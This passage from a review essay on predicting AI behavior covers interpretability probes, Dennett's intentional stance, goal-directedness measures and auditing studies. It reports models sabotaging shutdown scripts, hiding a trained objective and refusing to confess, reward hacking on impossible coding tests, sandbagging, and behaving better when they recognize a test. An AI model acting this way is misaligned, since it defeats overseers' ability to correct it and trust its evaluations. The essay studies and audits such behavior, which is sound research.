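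Probes sometimes keep their advantage on new inputs. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe predicted behavior better than the model's own confidence did for all six models tested, without refitting, when researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. Its average lead was 0.10.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a public competition held in 2026, makes the comparison on olympiad mathematics (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it, and a type of change, such as new variable names or an irrelevant extra sentence. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the altered versions. Rewording one problem cut the success rate of GPT-5.2, a strong model, from 100% to 60%, although the organizers picked this example to show that their changes can affect performance.

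In a trial with an 8-billion-weight model, a probe predicted robustness correctly 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence did so 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The margins of error overlap. The comparison also favors the classifier, because its confidence signals came from the model's reasoning, while the probe read the model's state at the end of the problem, before that reasoning began. Neither method used a tested mechanism. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists October 25 as the deadline for entries and December 11 as the date of a workshop on the results.

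### What remains to be tried on frontier models

The best evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies now sell. Huang and colleagues did not run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-weight model because it needed too much computation. Li and colleagues' method needs many networks trained on the same data, and no company will train 270 versions of a frontier model. Li and colleagues also expect random differences between training runs, and the roles of individual heads, to matter less in larger models, which would make both harder to use for prediction.

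*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes on frontier models for a narrower purpose, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes complemented classifiers that see only the text, but both still had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of input. These probes classify the user's request, so they don't predict what the model will do.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that researchers should use internals to find likely failures before users do. They rate four families of methods on whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns lowest, as meeting none of the three. That seems too harsh, since attention patterns did predict the behavior of the held-out bracket networks.

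The counting illusion in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that researchers can predict a specific error from the mechanism of a commercial model. But that was one behavior, and no one measured how often such predictions succeed. No test described here used a mechanism found in a frontier model to make many predictions about unfamiliar inputs and compared their accuracy with that of predictions based on the model's outputs. The tests also didn't cover long tasks, in which a model takes hundreds of steps and its earlier actions create the unfamiliar conditions.

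## Predicting from goals and beliefs instead of mechanisms

People predict one another every day without knowing how brains work. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, imagines overhearing Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. A listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist who tracked particles would have to calculate every turn and near miss on the drive home to make the same prediction.

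The listener relies on an intentional-level explanation, which accounts for behavior by goals and beliefs without describing how the brain implements them. It competes with mechanistic explanation because it also applies to untried cases, such as this husband, whom the listener may never have heard of before.

### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances:

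- The physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what happens to a pot left on the burner.
- The design stance assumes that the thing will do what its designers meant it to do. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.
- The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to do whatever best serves those wants.

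Mechanistic hypotheses about neural networks are closest to the design stance, since they describe what a network's parts do and leave out the chips that run the calculation. But unlike someone reading a clock, researchers who propose a circuit can't take the design for granted and have to find out what training produced.

Each stance fails under some conditions. If someone fills the alarm clock with liquid helium, we can no longer predict from its design whether it will ring, and we have to use physics instead. The intentional stance gives no clear prediction for people who are exhausted or who hold contradictory beliefs. Even when it works, it predicts outcomes better than details. When a chess opponent has dozens of legal moves, a player may find, as Dennett says, only half a dozen with anything to be said for them, and can expect the opponent to choose one of those. Likewise, we can often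 predict which side a politician will take in a dispute, but not the words of the speech.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses an idea from information theory to argue that goals and beliefs are more than a convenient way of talking. Listing every dot in a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, "ten black, ten white, and so on" describes the picture in far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

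The pattern can be real even if some dots are wrong. If each dot has a chance $q$ of being wrong, an efficient code for the errors takes about

$$900 \times \big[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big] \text{ bits},$$

plus a few bits for the rule. That comes to 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 730 bits when 25% are. At 50% it reaches 900, so the rule saves nothing and the bars have disappeared.

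Goals can compress behavior much more than this. Dennett's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rule can predict every future state exactly, but only with an enormous amount of calculation. An observer who recognizes the chess player can look at the position and work out the computer's likely next move in her head. Her prediction may fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine, but it takes so much less work that some errors are acceptable.

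Pizzochero and Ratti use the same criterion to define the patterns that a network's training data share with a new input. But a short description of past data may not hold for future data. For example, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both compress the record of emeralds.

### Objections from Churchland and Block

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, accepts that people predict each other remarkably well, but thinks they do it with a theory that may be false. This theory, "folk psychology", has rough laws. For example, someone who wants a result and believes that an action will bring it about will take that action if able to, unless other desires interfere. Churchland argues that the theory explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run, and that it has hardly improved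 since Sophocles. People once applied it to the wind and the sea too, but had to stop. He expects neuroscience to replace it.

Dennett replies that neuroscience will surely predict some behavior that goals and beliefs get wrong, but it may require so much calculation that few people would want to switch. He considers it only a hunch that there is a pattern both more accurate and easy to use. Even if Churchland's forecast is wrong, his list is useful to someone judging a prediction because it identifies areas where goals and beliefs don't help predict anything. Neural networks have such areas too. For example, no description of Claude 3.5 Haiku's goals or beliefs would have led anyone to expect that the characters "@@" would make it misjudge the length of a line.

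Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent. His example is a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up each reply in a stored list of all sensible conversations of that length. Ben-Yami (2005) objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that if the machine lacks intelligence, it does so because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes.

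Dennett points out, though not in response to Block, that the number of cases a system must handle explodes as its abilities grow. In this example, if each of 20 turns allowed 1,000 sensible remarks, the list would need $10^{60}$ conversations, far more than the roughly $10^{50}$ atoms in the Earth. Anything that converses well in practice must therefore generate its replies by some compact and general method.

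Block's argument is about intelligence, but his example also applies to prediction. During the hour, someone can predict the machine's replies just as well by treating it as a thoughtful person. After that, a person would keep talking, but the machine would have no entry to look up. Someone who knew how the machine worked could predict this, even though a thousand perfect one-hour conversations would not reveal it.

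### Counterfactuals from goals

Woodward holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would change under interventions, and explanations in terms of goals often do this. If Mrs. Gardner's husband had found the wine shop closed, he would probably have tried another. If she had told him there was wine in the house, he would have driven straight home.

People can test such claims without examining anyone's brain. Dennett considers a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by will understand it. Changing the color of the letters matters much less than changing what the sign means. By changing one thing at a time, experimenters can therefore show that what people come to believe affects what they do.

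An agent's goal can be used to predict what it would do under an unusually wide range of conditions. An agent that finds one route blocked looks for another, so a prediction based on its goal can still be right when an obstacle would make a prediction based on a fixed routine wrong. Predictions from goals are reliable only if the agent remains competent and the predictor has identified the right goal.

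### When several goals fit

We can find a goal to fit any behavior. Dennett points out that we could treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This predicts its behavior perfectly, but he dismisses the case because we already knew the lectern would stay put, so the invented goal adds no predictive power.

That rules out silly goals but not serious rival interpretations. In another of Dennett's examples, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Over the years they predict her behavior about equally well, each treating occasional errors as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation was right, even after one of these predictions comes true.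 He accepts that examining the details closely enough beforehand might have shown what she would do, but says this would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" were rival explanations that predicted the same behavior throughout training, so the agent's success there wasn't evidence for one over the other. When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent made this mistake much less often.

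### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. A system is goal-directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its choices better than chance. For a single choice among $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}.$$

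Here $s$ is the situation, $d$ is the choice, and $U$ measures how well the outcome serves the goal. The model $\pi_\beta$ describes an agent that pursues the goal with skill $\beta$. An agent with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a large $\beta$ nearly always picks the best option. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ best predicts the agent's choices, so an unskilled agent can still count as having a goal.

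In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent does so 80% of the time as well, and the score is

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

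The same calculation reproduces the CoinRun problem. Suppose a mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is.

| Where the cheese is | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "end up on the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On either side, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

As long as the cheese stays on the right, both goals get a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions observed. They suggest that seeing how behavior changes under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

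They also tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it toward a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best strategy's score fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting narrower goal stayed high, because the strategy headed for the nearest goal squares.

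The result depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing what it does, so measuring a language model's goals by the text it writes would reveal little. MacDermott and colleagues think reverse engineering a network might eventually show which outcomes it pursues, but in 2024 they considered behavioral measures more practical.

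In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such measure can be objective. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about get the same score. It is also unclear how specific the stated goal should be, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the score soon becomes too hard to calculate. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

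This is less of a problem for prediction than it sounds. Dennett agrees that people are free to choose the intentional stance, but insists that how well it predicts is objective. Choosing "this cheese" or "any food" as the goal makes no difference to the predictions until someone replaces the cheese with nuts. A score for predictions about cheese can't be used to predict what will happen with nuts.

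### Preferences in language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in language models by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They tried to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model would tend to choose the outcome with the higher utility. This is possible only if the choices are fairly consistent. For instance, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Larger models' choices fit the assigned utilities better, which the researchers took as evidence that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of the implied values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that the model, a leading one at the time, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

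If such utilities are stable, they predict choices that nobody has yet offered the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent preferences often changed with the format of the question. GPT-4o's unequal valuation of lives depended largely on forcing it to choose, since it tended to treat the lives as equal when the format allowed that answer. A preference about lives should survive a change in the answer format, much as the effect of the "Free Lunch" sign survives a change in its lettering. The utilities may still predict answers to more forced choices of the same kind, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a model would do if it controlled an ambulance service.

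Behavior is also hard to interpret because it depends on both goals and beliefs. An agent that fails to reach a target may not be aiming for it, or may be wrong about where it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a language model that had to find its way across a grid. The model's activations contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. Such a map could show whether a wrong turn was a sensible step given a mistaken belief. The researchers conclude that behavioral tests alone are not enough to characterize how an agent pursues its goals.

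### Misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning

The most surprising behavior of this kind appeared when Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.

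In a control experiment, the model was trained on code that was just as insecure, but the users had requested it for a computer security class. That training didn't produce the broad misbehavior. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself, as someone thinking about goals would expect.

Yet hardly anyone expected the main result. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a list of possible findings that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. The explanation that the training had taught the model to act like a malicious character was easy to give once the result was known, but explanations fitted to known results need further support.

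Some of that support came from the model's internal activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after such fine-tuning. One feature that became more active responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a fine-tuned model behave better. In some cases the feature also revealed a change when the researchers' main behavioral test still found no misbehavior.

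Here the goal-level and mechanistic explanations support each other. The idea of a malicious character explains why a model that writes bad code also gives hostile answers, while the feature gives researchers something to measure and change. The feature also makes the idea testable. If a new kind of fine-tuning activates the feature strongly, broad misbehavior should follow, and if the misbehavior doesn't appear, the explanation is at best incomplete.

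### A drive for self-preservation

Changing the prompt can sometimes distinguish between two possible goals without access to a model's internals. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown. Many readers saw this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation.

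Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suggested a more ordinary explanation. The prompt included instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but didn't specify which mattered more. A model might therefore have sabotaged the shutdown just to complete its task. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed the prompt to specify that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped completely in the models they tested. A strong drive to survive should have caused at least some sabotage even then.

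Palisade's later experiments, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), show that this explanation is incomplete. Some models interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to, and the rate depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. The results from the clarified prompt are good evidence about the original cases, but they don't rule out other causes in other models. They also wouldn't reveal a model that wanted to survive but cooperated because it recognized that it was being tested.

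### How far trained values carry over

Developers try to give models values as well as discover the ones they already have. A model that really has a value should act on it in situations unlike those used in training, just as someone honest about money is usually honest about other things. Researchers at Anthropic have reported both successful and disappointing results.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models then almost never misbehaved in a test built on fictional dilemmas, although advising someone else is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Documents explaining how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate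 audits.

In the December 2026 update on the interpretability team's priorities, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found training that didn't carry over. Because of this poor generalization, the fact that developers trained a model to be honest is weak support for a prediction about an unfamiliar situation. A good score on situations resembling the training data adds little. Success in a very different situation, such as the transfer from advice to conduct, is better evidence that the model has something like a general value.

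### Reading beliefs from internals

When too many goals and beliefs fit a system's behavior, researchers might try to find the right ones inside the system. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", which would be a running record of a system's most important propositional attitudes. These are attitudes toward a claim, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it to be.

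He reviews existing methods and finds that each covers only part of the task. Researchers can use a probe to test for a belief they already have in mind, but not to list the model's other beliefs. A sparse autoencoder may find features for "door" and "locked" without showing whether the model believes that the door is locked, doubts it or wants it to be true. A model's written reasoning contains whole claims, but may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

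Another question is what makes a pattern of activity represent one claim rather than another. Williams and colleagues recommend separating a representation's vehicle, the internal activity that carries the information, from its content, what it is about. In the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, researchers might find the direction that controls this behavior and label it "the year is 2024". But the direction might represent only the presence of the characters "2024". The two labels lead to different predictions for a prompt that mentions "the year after 2023", so researchers can test which is better.

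Nobody has yet produced such a log for a large model. It wouldn't make goals redundant, because a list of beliefs and desires predicts an action only when combined with an assumption about how the system acts on them. The internals would help us choose between rival interpretations, such as those of Brown and Jones.

### When to fall back on mechanisms

Dennett considers the physical stance the most accurate, followed by the design stance and then the intentional stance, and when their predictions conflict, he trusts the more accurate one. But the more accurate stances require more calculation, so it makes sense to start by predicting from goals and beliefs and switch stances only when there is a reason to.

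The clearest reason to study a system's mechanism is that two plausible goals fit its past behavior but lead to different predictions about the case to be decided, as in CoinRun. If testers can create a situation that separates the two goals, as they can by moving the coin, doing so takes less work than studying the network. If they can't, or if the system might behave differently because it detects the test, they have to look inside the system, as auditors do when they search a model for a hidden objective.

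Another reason to look at the mechanism is that the system has been damaged or modified. After an engineer deletes some of a model's attention heads, the goals that described the intact model may no longer predict its behavior. A third reason is that the model's behavior changes when someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter to an agent with the supposed goal, such as the format of a question about human lives. The goal then isn't controlling the behavior in the way the predictor assumed, and an account of how the model processes the question may predict the behavior better.

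## Audits with and without access to a model's internals

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a goal it would not disclose, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The hidden goal was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, the researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly like. These ranged from harmless preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as never advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

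An auditor who asks a model for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate. A list of such quirks supports predictions only about the quirks on it. An auditor who knows why the model adds chocolate can also make predictions about the five preferences that its training left out.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective. Since that team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered.

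AI auditors can replay the game many times with different tools, whereas people can't replay it once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent found the objective in 13% of runs, or 42% when a further step pooled the findings of many runs. Tools for reading the model's internals and for searching its training data were both key to finding it. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded when the internals tool, a sparse autoencoder, was trained on text that included the invented documents, and failed when it was trained on text that didn't, so the first autoencoder may have been little more than a way to search for those documents.

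Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then took away the training data. Their agents could converse with the model and read English translations of its activations. Some of these agents still identified the root cause, often because the translations described a quirk as a known bias of reward models. This is good evidence that auditors with access to a model's internals can uncover a hidden objective without searching its training data, but these auditors had some help. The translator started as a copy of the audited model. Although its training as a translator didn't include the invented documents, its weights already held some knowledge of them, so its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations. The researchers also built it for a layer where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Translations from a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward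 models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

The translations helped agents connect quirks to a cause, but didn't help them find more quirks. They were nearly a distraction for agents that could search the early training text, because a query such as "reward model" turned up the Oxford study almost immediately.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools on 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers taught each behavior to some models with documents describing it and to others with example conversations. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The stronger method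 reduced confessions by models taught with documents from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It could always converse with the model. Some of the other tools changed how the auditor prompted the model, for example by writing the start of the model's answer. In the "bulk" versions of these tools, a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts and the auditor received all the results.

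| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success on all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Auditor starts the model's answer, in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not in bulk | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |

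Five of the tools, including the last one in the table, use the model's internals. On models taught with documents and given the weaker training against confession, these five raised the average success rate to 46.9%, from 40.2% with conversation alone. One of the five, pushing activations toward honesty, did 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. On models taught with conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference. After the stronger training against confession, they did 3 to 4 points worse than conversation alone.

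Well-designed questioning therefore beat access to internals, but mostly on models taught with documents. Having the model continue raw text in bulk succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of these models. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models taught with conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behavior may well reproduce something like them when asked to continue raw text. If so, the best questioning tool also worked largely by recovering training data. On the hardest group, which was taught with conversations and given the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

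How much access to internals helps also depends on what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three methods that used the model's internals improved on questioning alone when the bias concerned race, but altering the model's activations made the auditor less successful when the bias concerned age.

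Questioning also failed in a 2025 auditing game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, where access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Evidence that auditors don't use

A tool can give an auditor useful evidence that the auditor then fails to act on. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint. But the auditors asked the model general questions about puzzles and code, and never gave it the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

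Auditors also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text continuation, the auditing agent never used it, which partly explains why the tool didn't help until a second model wrote the prompts. Tools that pushed models toward honesty misled the auditors, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the auditors spent their time on these false leads.

Access to the model's internals helped a great deal when the clue was easy to follow up. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. Two of the bulk questioning tools each reached 15.

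None of the five internal tools helped with the model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. This may be because three of the tools read activations on only 50 general prompts, and a behavior that depends on who the user is may have little effect on those activations. Having the model write users' messages worked much better. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then compared how it treated people from different companies.

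Part of the gap may come from the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model by 2026 standards. A stronger model might make better use of the same clues. The gap also appears with behavioral evidence. Auditors who read transcript summaries describing one model's growing enthusiasm mistook it for flattery.

### Models that recognize tests

If a model can recognize a test and behaves differently when it does, its behavior in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the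 result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work.

Testers can add or remove such a sentence without access to internals. It is harder to know how often a model suspects an unannounced test. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to give full results for three extreme scenarios in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report it published about the model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage. The model had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognized the tests when it didn't say so.

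Anthropic has since looked for this silent recognition in its models' internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations from 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response if any translation referred to a test. They found such references in two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

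The method misses some cases. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected recognition of the test less often than that recognition appeared explicitly in the model's output. The researchers therefore recommend using the detection rates to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

Later system cards report that models often recognize they are being evaluated. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne summarizes the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which used an internal measure and found that the model recognized the evaluation, whether or not it said so, in about 29% of audit transcripts. hugobowne treats behavior in the other 71% as more reliable, which is right only if the measure rarely misses a case. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that internals linked recognition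 to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how the recognition changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

Anthropic tried to measure that effect in some earlier models by changing their activations. Researchers compared activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on similar prompts that don't, then subtracted the difference while the model ran.

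- Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehavior rose from 0% to 8%, according to the forum review *Balancing rigor and utility*.
- Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, while other evaluations changed little. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this result in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*.
- Claude Mythos Preview also cooperated more with misuse, but with little change in deception or power-seeking. It still misbehaved less than two earlier models did without any intervention.

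If the subtraction changed only the models' recognition of tests, these results suggest that ordinary tests made the models look somewhat safer than they were. But Anthropic suggests that for Opus 4.6, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in real use as well as in tests. In that case, suppressing this check would make the model worse at recognizing misuse, and the ordinary tests would have been accurate.

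Experiments on open models also give reason for caution. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple probes could detect when models recognized tests in all six models studied, with a best AUC above 0.7 for each, but that the internal signal only partly matched what the models said. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers pushed a small model's activations toward "evaluation" and found that it complied with harmful requests more often. Pushing them toward "deployment" made it safer, the reverse of what Anthropic found. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, or that pushing its activations changes only that belief.

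Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 presents its analysis of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. The analysis is meant to help readers decide how much weight to give the behavioral tests.

### Planted and natural tendencies

Researchers plant tendencies in models so that they know what an audit should find, but planted tendencies may be unusually easy to find. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that the behavioral changes from fine-tuning are concentrated in the difference between the original and the fine-tuned weights. A tendency that develops gradually over months of training may be spread more widely. On the other hand, the AuditBench models were trained not to confess, while a model may openly show a bad habit that developed naturally.

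An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a habit, sometimes answering English prompts in Russian or another language. Translations of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Internals helped explain this natural tendency, but people had already seen it in the model's outputs.

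Auditors in these games also know there is something to find, and AuditBench doesn't penalize them for making up to nine wrong guesses alongside a right one. A real audit must be able to clear a sound model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models among the five in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and accused neither of the others. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, and three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

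### From finding a tendency to predicting it

An auditor can succeed at AuditBench by naming a behavior, without predicting how often it will occur or what would prevent it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested predictions of that kind. An AI system searched ordinary transcripts for unexpected behavior and tried edits to the prompt, sampling 30 responses for each edit. In one case, a model wrote faulty code because of misleading parameter names, and renaming the parameters was the obvious edit to try.

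A second AI system, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some versions of this predictor could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or written translations of activations. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models and three families of predictors.

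The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other. By contrast, Huang and colleagues, who improved predictions with internals, started from variables whose causal role researchers had already tested. Karvonen and colleagues had more success by training models on the results of thousands of such edits. The models became better at predicting how edits would affect their own behavior, even in a kind of test not included in the training.

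The behaviors in this experiment were mostly simple, and anyone could check the answer by running the edited prompt. Developers often use internals where no such check is available, for example to report that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a report is reassuring only if it means the model would have respected the permission had it not seen the bypass as legitimate. They recommend testing this directly where possible, by changing the prompt or the activations and seeing whether the model still bypasses the permission.

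## Combining test results and mechanistic evidence in one judgment

Someone who has to approve a system often has both kinds of evidence, such as thousands of passed tests and a report from researchers who studied its mechanism. Neither is likely to be conclusive, so it matters how strong they are together. Medicine has the longest-running debate about this, because doctors have to decide whether a drug works using both patient trials and what biologists know about the body.

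### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that medical claims about causes need evidence of both kinds. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally have to establish that A makes a difference to B and that a mechanism linking them accounts for that difference. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, adds that researchers only have to show that a mechanism exists, not how it works in detail. A claim counts as established when researchers can properly use it as evidence for further claims.

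The thesis conflicts with the way many doctors rank evidence. Standard rankings put randomized trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom, if they include it at all. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, object that each kind of evidence can reveal the errors typical of the other.

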